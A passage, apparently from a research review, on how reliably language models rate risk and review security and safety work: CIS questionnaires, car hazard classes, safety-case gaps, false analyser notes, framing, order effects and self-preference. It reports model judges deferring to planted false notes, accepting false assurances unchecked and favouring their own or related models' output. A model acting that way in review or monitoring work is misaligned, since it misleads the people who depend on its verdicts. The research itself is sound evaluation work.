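The CIS Controls are a list of 18 groups of recommended security measures from the Center for Internet Security. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, wrote one question for each group and answered them as a fictional technology company. They asked 50 professionals and five models to act as an analyst whose employer relies on that company as a partner, and to rate the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model rated every answer five times.

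Of the 50 people, 32 described themselves as senior or expert, but only 21 worked in information security, including five in risk management. Most of the others had general technology jobs, so the study's "human experts" were not all experts in this task.

| The partner's answer | 50 people | ChatGPT 5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
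| Its inventory covers about 98% of equipment | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Its inventory covers about 85% of software | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| It scans for vulnerabilities monthly | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| It trains staff in security once a year | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Average of all 18 answers | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The five models together averaged 1.94, compared with 3.60 for all the people, 3.87 for the senior group and 3.12 for the less senior group. Pinto and colleagues write that every model differed significantly from every group, but their figures show no significant difference between ChatGPT 5 and the less senior group (p = 0.32).

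The models broadly agreed with people about which answers were more worrying. Across the 18 questions, the correlation between the models' average ratings and the average ratings of all 50 people was 0.81. It was 0.82 for the senior group and 0.60 for the rest. Agreement between one model and one person would be weaker, because averaging hides individual differences. The correlations also depend heavily on the question about the incomplete software inventory, which both groups rated the riskiest. Recalculating from the published averages without that question lowers the correlation with all 50 people to about 0.66.

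The models gave lower ratings than people did, and Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate risk. The data don't establish this, because nobody can say what the correct rating is for an invented company. People's ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. This is more than the 1.66-point gap between the human and model averages, so a typical model's rating would not have stood out among individual people's ratings.

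### Why are the ratings low here and high for bug reports?

Models tend to overrate the severity of software flaws, but they gave low risk ratings in this study, most likely because the texts came from different kinds of writers. Bug reporters argue that a flaw is serious, while companies answering a partner's questionnaire want to reassure. Pinto and colleagues deliberately made the answers mostly positive because real companies write that way. A model that largely accepts the writer's account would overrate bugs and underrate the risk from partners. Experienced assessors probably discount a company's description of itself, which would also explain why the senior group gave higher ratings than the less senior one. Researchers could test this explanation by giving models the same facts in a reassuring and an alarming version.

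The scale could also account for some of the gap. CVSS defines the answers for each metric, but Pinto and colleagues labelled only the two ends of their scale, so one person's 2 could mean the same as another's 4. Ratings can't go below 0, so when people disagree about a company that seems well run, the unusual answers will mostly be high and will pull the average up. People may also avoid the bottom of a scale, as most experts in Wunder and colleagues' survey did with the rating None.

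The questionnaire also requires a different judgment from a CVSS base score, which assumes that the flaw exists and rates what an attacker could do with it. A reviewer of the questionnaire has to judge how much danger remains when a company does most things properly. For the equipment inventory, a cautious person might wonder what is in the missing 2%, but the models evidently gave it little weight. In Feng and colleagues' study of bug reports, by contrast, models often assumed the worst about missing information, so neither tendency seems to be general.

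### Can models classify hazards in cars?

Carmakers have stricter rules for rating risk. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers imagine a fault in a particular situation and rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid harm. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a class. The lowest class, QM, requires only normal quality management, while classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

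*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 of these analyses from industrial projects. All concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. Two engineers reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of the labels, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The engineers were checking existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than rating from scratch, so the 90% may be a little high.

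The researchers gave nine recent models 1,000 of the cases, each with three similar analyses as examples. The models had to write an analysis rather than review one, but a model that can't work out the class itself is unlikely to notice when someone else gets it wrong. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, at 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over all the classes, so rare, serious ones count as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 chose the correct class for 41.5% of cases, compared with an average of about 30% across the nine models.

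The most dangerous error is to wrongly assign a hazard to QM, the class for hazards that need no special safety measures. The models made this error for 14.9% of the hazards that did need such measures. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For hazards in class C, the highest class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

With the shorter prompt, these dismissals account for at most about a fifth of the models' errors. In the other errors, the models rated a QM case too high or confused the classes above QM. Dismissals were far more common with the longer prompt, even though the models and cases were the same. It would therefore be hard to defend a general rule that models overrate risk or that they underrate it.

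Wu and colleagues also used a model, Qwen3.6-Max, as a judge. It scored the written parts of the analyses by comparing them with the engineers' versions, so it was not reviewing them unaided. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores closely followed those of certified engineers, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. By its scores, most models were nearly perfect at naming who could be hurt, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 on matching the engineers' account of how the fault would lead to the accident.

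Older studies also found that models had broad coverage but unreliable judgement. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared models with human experts on security risk analysis. The experts were more accurate overall, but the models had higher recall and, unlike the experts, raised some valid risks that were missing from the reference analysis. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT and other models how consumer products might fail and how to reduce the danger. Safety experts found significant limitations in the results, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*.

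### Can models find the gaps in a safety case?

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that the battery has enough charge for the mission. One defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. This is a good objection even if every monitor so far has worked, because the safety case has to include a reason to trust the reading.

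Three studies tested models on finding such gaps, all with models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Safety cases | Human comparison | Real gaps found | Spurious gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Parts of two | 123 defeaters written by people | Over half matched fully, under 15% missed; five new ones | Some noted, not counted |
| A model from OpenAI's GPT series | Two | Judgement of the developers of each case | 25% of 171 suggestions confirmed | About 5% beyond repair |
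| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Four | One researcher's ratings of the reviews | Not counted | Not counted |

The GPT-3.5 results come from Gohar and Lutz, who gave the model one claim at a time and no other information about the system. Most of the claims concerned equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and the others came from the drone's safety case. For the drone, the model's output also included five plausible dangers missing from the case, including attacks by birds, which do happen. The model did less well at identifying unstated assumptions. One claim about the accelerator relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts questioned whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not include that question.

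This result looks impressive for such an old model, but Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, give good reasons for caution in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested whether a method was effective, and concluded that none had shown that it was. The examples were small, and many were public before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating defeaters it had already seen. The concern about training data applies to the accelerator's case but is weaker for the drone's, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written and where the share of matches was similar.

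In a more demanding test, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) had a model suggest 171 defeaters for the accelerator's safety case and for one about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The developers of the two cases confirmed about 43 of the suggestions, a quarter, as reasonable doubts or errors. Viger (2025) reports in slides of the same title that only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. About half were specific about what was wrong, where and why, so many of the others were probably too vague to use.

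In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the method on safety cases and added about 32% of the model's suggestions. The practitioners and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed. The practitioners found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

Viger argues that false defeaters are a fairly safe kind of mistake because they create unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of a single suggestion, but if developers confirm only one in four suggestions, engineers who have to examine them all may become less careful. They may also stop looking for gaps that the model missed. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different job from writing or reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing models with a much cheaper aid, a checklist of common defeaters.

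The human judgements in these studies are not very reliable either. Two safety experts had scored the 171 suggestions from 0 to 2 on how well each explained what was wrong, where and why. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports kappa values for their agreement of between −0.02 and 0.44. For the cruise control suggestions, the experts gave the same score for the "why" part 56% of the time, about what chance would produce. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the suggestions that the two experts had scored alike, and it reached an average F1 of 0.84. Those suggestions are probably the clearer cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle the disputed ones.

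Yu and colleagues came closest to testing models on a full review. They knew of no earlier work that had used language models to review assurance cases. Their four models reviewed three safety cases and one security case against criteria from a published standard, such as whether each claim has support and whether the evidence is convincing. The researchers repeated this five times with each of three kinds of prompt, producing 960 reviews. One of them rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt included detailed steps and a worked example. The researcher had no independent expert review to compare with, so these ratings don't show how many of the gaps the models reported were real.

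The published examples include both kinds. In the case for a painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly found that nothing supported the claim about preventing overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap but also reported one in the claim about underdoses, which did have evidence. The two claims had the same label by mistake, which seems to have caused the error. Models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not supplied. A certifier with those documents would have to discard such objections.

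The models also scored the safety cases themselves. Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3 on a five-point scale, but they agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer could therefore get quite a different verdict by choosing another model. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements each, while Viger and colleagues' two industrial cases had 317 and 506.

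### Can models grade AI developers' safety reports?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced systems at an acceptable level. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a way for governments, researchers and civil society to grade them. Grades could expose weaknesses and push companies to improve, and regulators may one day have to judge whether a framework is adequate. A model that graded reliably would reduce the work involved, but few studies directly compare model and expert grades of these documents.

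The nearest available test compares policy documents. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of the Japan AI Safety Institute had five open-weight models rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers did the same for two pairs of documents, each pairing the British AI safety institute's research agenda with a different White House document. The researchers' scores were close to one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. For comparison, two people choosing scores at random would differ by an average of 1.9 points if every score were equally likely.

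The people also worked from summaries and comparisons that models had written, so the test does not cover errors in reading the original documents. A grader of safety reports would have to read those documents and judge whether the company's evidence supports its claims. Semitsu and colleagues did not ask the models to make that judgment.

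## What besides the facts changes a model's verdict?

A model can judge the same code differently depending on who supposedly wrote it, how the task is worded and what someone else has already concluded. In the best-controlled test on security flaws, false notes claiming that a safety check existed reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. The order in which two candidates appear and a confident tone can also change the verdict, and some models change their answers when asked the same question again.

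### The reporter's own words

If a report calls its finding critical, the reader tends to start from that assumption. Elastic calls this kind of framing the biggest source of incorrect triage, for people as well as for models, and the hardest bias to counter. Early versions of Elastic's triage system adopted the report's language without independently verifying it in over 30% of analyses.

Elastic now has the model check for signs of this, such as a severity score that matches the reporter's. A match proves little by itself, because reporters are sometimes right. Elastic hasn't published how often the problem still occurs, or how many affected analyses led to wrong decisions. A model can repeat a reporter's phrase and still reach the right verdict. To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers have to keep the code fixed and change only the words around it.

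### Wrong notes about the same code

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) did this with notes from a static analyser. Many review systems give a model such notes as evidence, but the notes can report a flaw that isn't there or miss a real one.

The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real vulnerabilities. Each pair contains a flawed function and its fixed version. Their analyser listed each function's risky operations, the checks that protected each operation and anything the function failed to guarantee.

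To write a *false assurance*, they took a flawed function and replaced the true warning with a claim that the missing check was there. One such note cited line 12 as the check, but that line only made the function return an error code. To write a *false alarm*, they took the fixed function and claimed that its check was missing or didn't work. A careful reader could disprove either kind of note from the code alone.

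Any note draws attention to the operation it mentions, which could change a verdict even if the note were true. Liu and Gao therefore compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function, which isolates the effect of the note being false.

The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. These are the results for the first four:

| Model | Flaws found: true notes | Flaws found: false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | Fixed functions cleared: false alarms |
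|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The deepseek-v4-pro figures come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind, and the others from 83 flawed and 67 fixed functions. With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. False alarms made it more accurate. The model typically went to the line the note mentioned, found the check that the note said was missing, and cleared the function.

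Two of the models look immune to false assurances, but they called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes said. A model like that has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

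Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four results, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. They disclose that no outside party time-stamped the prediction. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven models. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of real flaws in four of the seven, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

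The models seem to have checked alarms but accepted assurances without checking them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When given the claims separately and asked only to check them, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check. Assurances are also somewhat harder to disprove, because the model has to establish that the code lacks a check. In 57 pairs of fixed and flawed functions, it refuted every false claim about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the flawed ones.

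Giving the two smaller DeepSeek configurations the analyser's full, accurate notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. In this test, wrong assurances from the analyser could hurt more than those notes helped.

### Telling the model to check, and making it check

Liu and Gao tried to make the model less trusting of the notes by rewording each assurance as a claim to verify. With this wording, deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. The gain was statistically strong, but they had picked the wording as the best of four on the same functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave a smaller gain that was not significant even on the original functions. Printing the cited line next to the note didn't help, although the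 line contradicted the note.

Adding a separate step to check the claims worked better. In one call, the model compares the analyser's claims with the function and marks each as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the code that decides it. In a second call, it audits the function with the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as such, and a list of the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs, of which 141 had a usable false assurance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). Its accuracy didn't change when the analyser's notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant, and the model found slightly fewer flaws when the notes were true.

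Part of the 12-point gain may be specific to the experiment. Deepseek-chat found about 60% of the same flaws when given plain true notes, so the extra step did more than cancel the effect of the false assurances. Every false assurance in the test concerned the operation with the flaw, so a list of contradicted claims directed the model to the flaw. An analyser's ordinary mistakes will often concern harmless code, and listing those would not help the model find a flaw.

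Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat judge the function before it saw any notes, much as Elastic's second reviewer scores a report before reading the first analysis. Judging the function first made true notes more useful but gave little protection against false assurances. Elastic's second reviewer also still starts from the reporter's text, so it isn't independent of the reporter.

All the models in the study come from Chinese developers, and most ran with reasoning switched off. They were given short functions without the surrounding code. A reviewer that can trace a value through a whole program has more ways to catch a false assurance, but it also has more assurances to check.

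### Authors, task wording and earlier verdicts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed context that was less closely tied to the code. They gave eight models C, C++, Java and Python functions from PrimeVul and a second collection, and varied one sentence of the prompt at a time. The sentence attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, mentioned either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed flaw, or reported that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. The researchers also tested a second wording of each.

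They express susceptibility as the change in recall between the reassuring and alarming versions, relative to recall with a neutral prompt. Averaged over all models, languages and wordings, susceptibility was 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for author labels, but models differed widely. This table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of C and C++ functions that a model flagged when the alarming sentence replaced the reassuring one. The first number in each cell is for flawed functions, and the second is for harmless ones.

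| Model | Author | Consequences of a mistake | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 / +16 | +20 / +23 | +25 / +20 |
| Llama 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |

The author's status had little overall effect on the three commercial models, though Claude's verdicts flipped in both directions, leaving a small net change. GPT-5.2 contradicted an explicit earlier verdict of "vulnerable".

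In nearly every case, the alarming sentence led a model to flag more flawed functions and about as many more harmless ones. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob. They also looked at nine flawed functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only when the prompt named the senior engineer as the author. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more and was clearly wrong about five.

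They argue that the models were not using the context sensibly, since a closer look at harmless code would find nothing wrong with it. For earlier verdicts, this argument is weaker than it seems, because the models could barely tell flawed functions from harmless ones. Half the functions in the set were flawed, and the models' precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, so flagging at random would have done about as well. A reviewer who can't tell from the code has good reason to give weight to an earlier analysis, and doing so raises both numbers.

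The effect of the task wording is better evidence of bias, because a sentence about delays contains no information about the code. That sentence lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning about missed flaws changed it by less than one point. A triage team trying to reduce noise could easily write a similar sentence into its own instructions.

Most of the added sentences changed the models' verdicts more for flaws that require following a program's logic than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The models had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer, which may have limited their reasoning.

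### Reviewers that can run the code

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is less influenced by someone else's opinion when it can check a claim itself. Four models judged whether another AI agent had completed tasks involving databases, files, web research and software repairs, rather than security reports. The judges could inspect the results and run code. In some runs, their instructions included a mistaken note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

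The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's otherwise correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the work anyway. Brown and colleagues classified most of the harmful changes for the two Claude models in the study (67% and 75%) as cases like this, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. A panel of three models did the classifying, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, also broke ties and was one of the two Claude judges. The percentages are therefore less certain than the number of changed verdicts.

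On four of Brown and colleagues' five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success, which seems at first to contradict Liu and Gao. The difference may lie in how easily a judge can disprove each claim. Liu and Gao's false alarms concerned a particular check, which the model could find. Brown and colleagues' note stated only that some requirements were unmet, which a judge can rule out only by going through all of them. If this explanation, which neither team tested, is right, a model reviewer would find a vague accusation harder to dismiss than a precise one.

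Adding one line to the prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reach its own conclusion reduced the share of its correct verdicts that notes spoiled from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of its wrong verdicts that correct notes fixed from 30% to 12%. If the model would have been right on 80 of 100 items without any notes, the notes would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones without the line, and spoil about 4 and fix 2 with it. The line would help overall in that case. But Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing exactly what kind of note it had to counter, and Liu and Gao's best instruction had also looked strong until they tried it on new functions.

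### Order, length and tone

When maintainers rank reports by having a model compare them in pairs, the order of the reports in each pair can affect the model's choice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries, once in each order. Swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's choices and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

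Stronger models usually give more consistent verdicts. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often, but MiniMax-M2.7 still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models and measured how far each model's choices departed from an even split between positions. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A model with an even split can still reverse verdicts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Among the 16 models the paper tested for reversals, the median rate was 9% on an easier set of comparisons and 17% on a harder one.

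If swapping the order of two candidates reverses a model's verdict, that is a useful sign that the model can't separate them, but a stable verdict is weaker evidence that it can. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict.

Results conflict on whether models favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models, and suggest that length bias has shrunk since 2023. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which the longer answer elaborated without adding facts, which separates length from quality better. Three of its judges favored the longer answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). The effect evidently depends on the model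 and the test. None of these experiments on order and length used security reports.

Models tend to favor confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610. The judging prompt can change the size of this effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive phrasing shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt, by no more than 2 under the most resistant prompt and by up to 14 under the least resistant. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern in their notes, which had less effect as the wording weakened from "definitely" to "might". Even so, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

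If this carries over to triage, it puts careful reporters at a disadvantage. A reporter who writes that a flaw might be exploitable, and explains what they couldn't confirm, gives maintainers better information than one who simply calls it Critical.

### The same question, asked again

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the likeliest next word, so the same prompt should produce the same output. In practice the output often varies, probably because cloud services process many requests together and tiny rounding differences add up.

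In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked four models to compare answers at temperature zero and repeated every comparison ten times. On one widely used set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated in close cases. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, it changed about 40% of the time.

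Security reviews vary by similar amounts. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a system judged 8,115 possible flaws in Pillow, a Python image library, in ten identical runs. It gave 93.1% of them the same verdict every time and switched between "buggy" and "false positive" on 509 (6.3%). The number of flaws it reported stayed fairly steady, but the list of flaws changed. A team that ran the system once could not tell which findings would disappear in another run.

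Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's verdicts more often than rerunning the same prompt. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that classified the security of 200 *skills*, add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. At temperature zero, 5.5% of the classifications changed between runs and 9% changed with the wording of the prompt.

These rates are much lower than the 43% of severity ratings that experts changed when they rescored the same descriptions for Wunder and colleagues. The comparison favors the models, because the experts rated hard cases nine months apart and chose among several levels. Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. Among the models that Norman and colleagues tested for test-retest reliability, Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992 out of 1, and also the strongest preference for one position.

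## Do models favour their own writing, or that of related models?

Elastic has one Claude process check the work of another, and Anthropic has a second copy of Mythos Preview confirm what the first one reports. A maintainer who uses a model to review incoming reports may also give it text that the same model wrote for the reporter. If models favour their own writing, these reviews will be too lenient, and a model that ranks reports from several models will place its own too high.

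*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. *Family bias* is the same tendency towards models from the same developer or lineage. Researchers have found both in some recent models, but other models show no preference or rate their own work too low. Much of the bias reported in early studies probably came from poor judging rather than favouritism. No published study appears to have measured either bias on vulnerability reports, so estimates for triage rely on studies of chat answers, medical advice, image captions and program code.

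### Why counting wins misleads

A strong model may prefer its own reports because they are better. Suppose models A and B each write up the same 100 findings, and A judges which report in each pair is better. It picks its own 70 times. Experts who don't know which model wrote which report compare the same pairs and prefer A's 60 times. A's self-preference is therefore 10 percentage points, not the 20 we would get by comparing its choices with an even split. If the experts had preferred A's report 75 times, A's 70 picks would show a bias of 5 points against its own reports.

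| | A picks its own report | A picks B's report |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer A's report (60 pairs) | 54 | 6 |
| Experts prefer B's report (40 pairs) | 16 | 24 |

A wrongly preferred its own report in 16 pairs and B's in 6, which accounts for the 10-point difference. But the 16 errors may have little to do with who wrote the reports. They may involve flaws that A can't assess well, in which case it would have chosen a poor report by any author. To test this, researchers can take the 40 pairs in which the experts preferred B's report and replace A's report with one by a third model, C, that the experts also ranked below B's. If A picks C's report 14 times, most of the errors come from A's poor judgement of these findings, and authorship accounts for only 2 of the 16.

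### Early studies and a regression

In 2023 a team led by Lianmin Zheng (not the Zheng of the HackerOne study) compared how often models and people preferred each model's answers, and took the models' stronger preference for their own answers as a sign of bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked this preference to *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured it, and further training strengthened both the recognition and the preference, according to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025).

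Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, object that such comparisons can mistake a better writer, or a more generous marker, for a biased one. They fit a single equation to all the judges' scores:

score = α + δ + β × quality + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

*Quality* is the average score from three human raters. Each judge has its own δ, for how high its scores are overall, and its own β, for how closely they follow the human ones. *Own* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is how much higher a judge scores its own answers at equal quality. *Family* is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, which keeps family bias (λ) separate from self-preference. The constant α applies to every score, and η adjusts for criteria on which scores tend to be high or low. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so the judge gives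 an answer of quality 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and human raters and the same nine models scored the 5,364 answers on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

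The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but large enough to reverse the order of two models as close as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human scores are an unreliable basis for measuring such small effects. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. However, the pattern held when the researchers controlled for the length of the answers and when they replaced the human scores with those of a separate family of models.

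### Gold labels, and judges that are only guessing

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as in the example with A and B, by subtracting the win rate outside judges gave a model from the win rate it gave itself. The outside judges were three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their majority verdict, called the *gold label*, matched people's choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

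The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, preferring them in 52.3% of pairs when the gold labels favoured them in 54.5%. Without the gold labels, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself mildly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues describe each choice with a simple model:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(d + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

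If d is the quality gap between the two answers and b is the judge's bias, self-preference is the average of σ(d + b) − σ(d), which depends on the gap as well as the bias. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (d = 0), but less than 2 when the judge's own answer is far better (d = 3). A strong but biased model will therefore look fair if its opponents are weak.

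A weak model can appear strongly biased towards its own writing even if it has no such preference. A model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B should lose most comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, but if it chose at random, it would award itself about half of them. This may help explain why small models looked by far the most biased in these tests. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B did so by only 2.1.

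Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation. They repeated four earlier studies and kept only the items where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same rival, like C's reports in the example. The table gives some of their results. The middle column is the average probability that the judge picked its own inferior answer, and the last column is that figure minus the probability that it picked the other model's inferior answer.

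| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, general instructions | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
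| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, this baseline removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The reduction varied widely. In some cases it exceeded 100% because the preference turned negative, and these cases offset others in which much of the bias remained.

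The smallest Qwen model was evidently guessing, and its bias disappeared. The larger Qwen models kept more of theirs, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Some of the remaining bias may come from errors in the gold labels. If the outside judges wrongly mark a strong model's answer as inferior, the model will look biased for correctly preferring it. For news summaries, the labels came from GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4. If GPT-5 favours GPT-4's summaries, the ones it marked as worse were probably especially poor, which would help explain why GPT-4 avoided them.

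### What recent models do

Nearly all the judges in those studies are now old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

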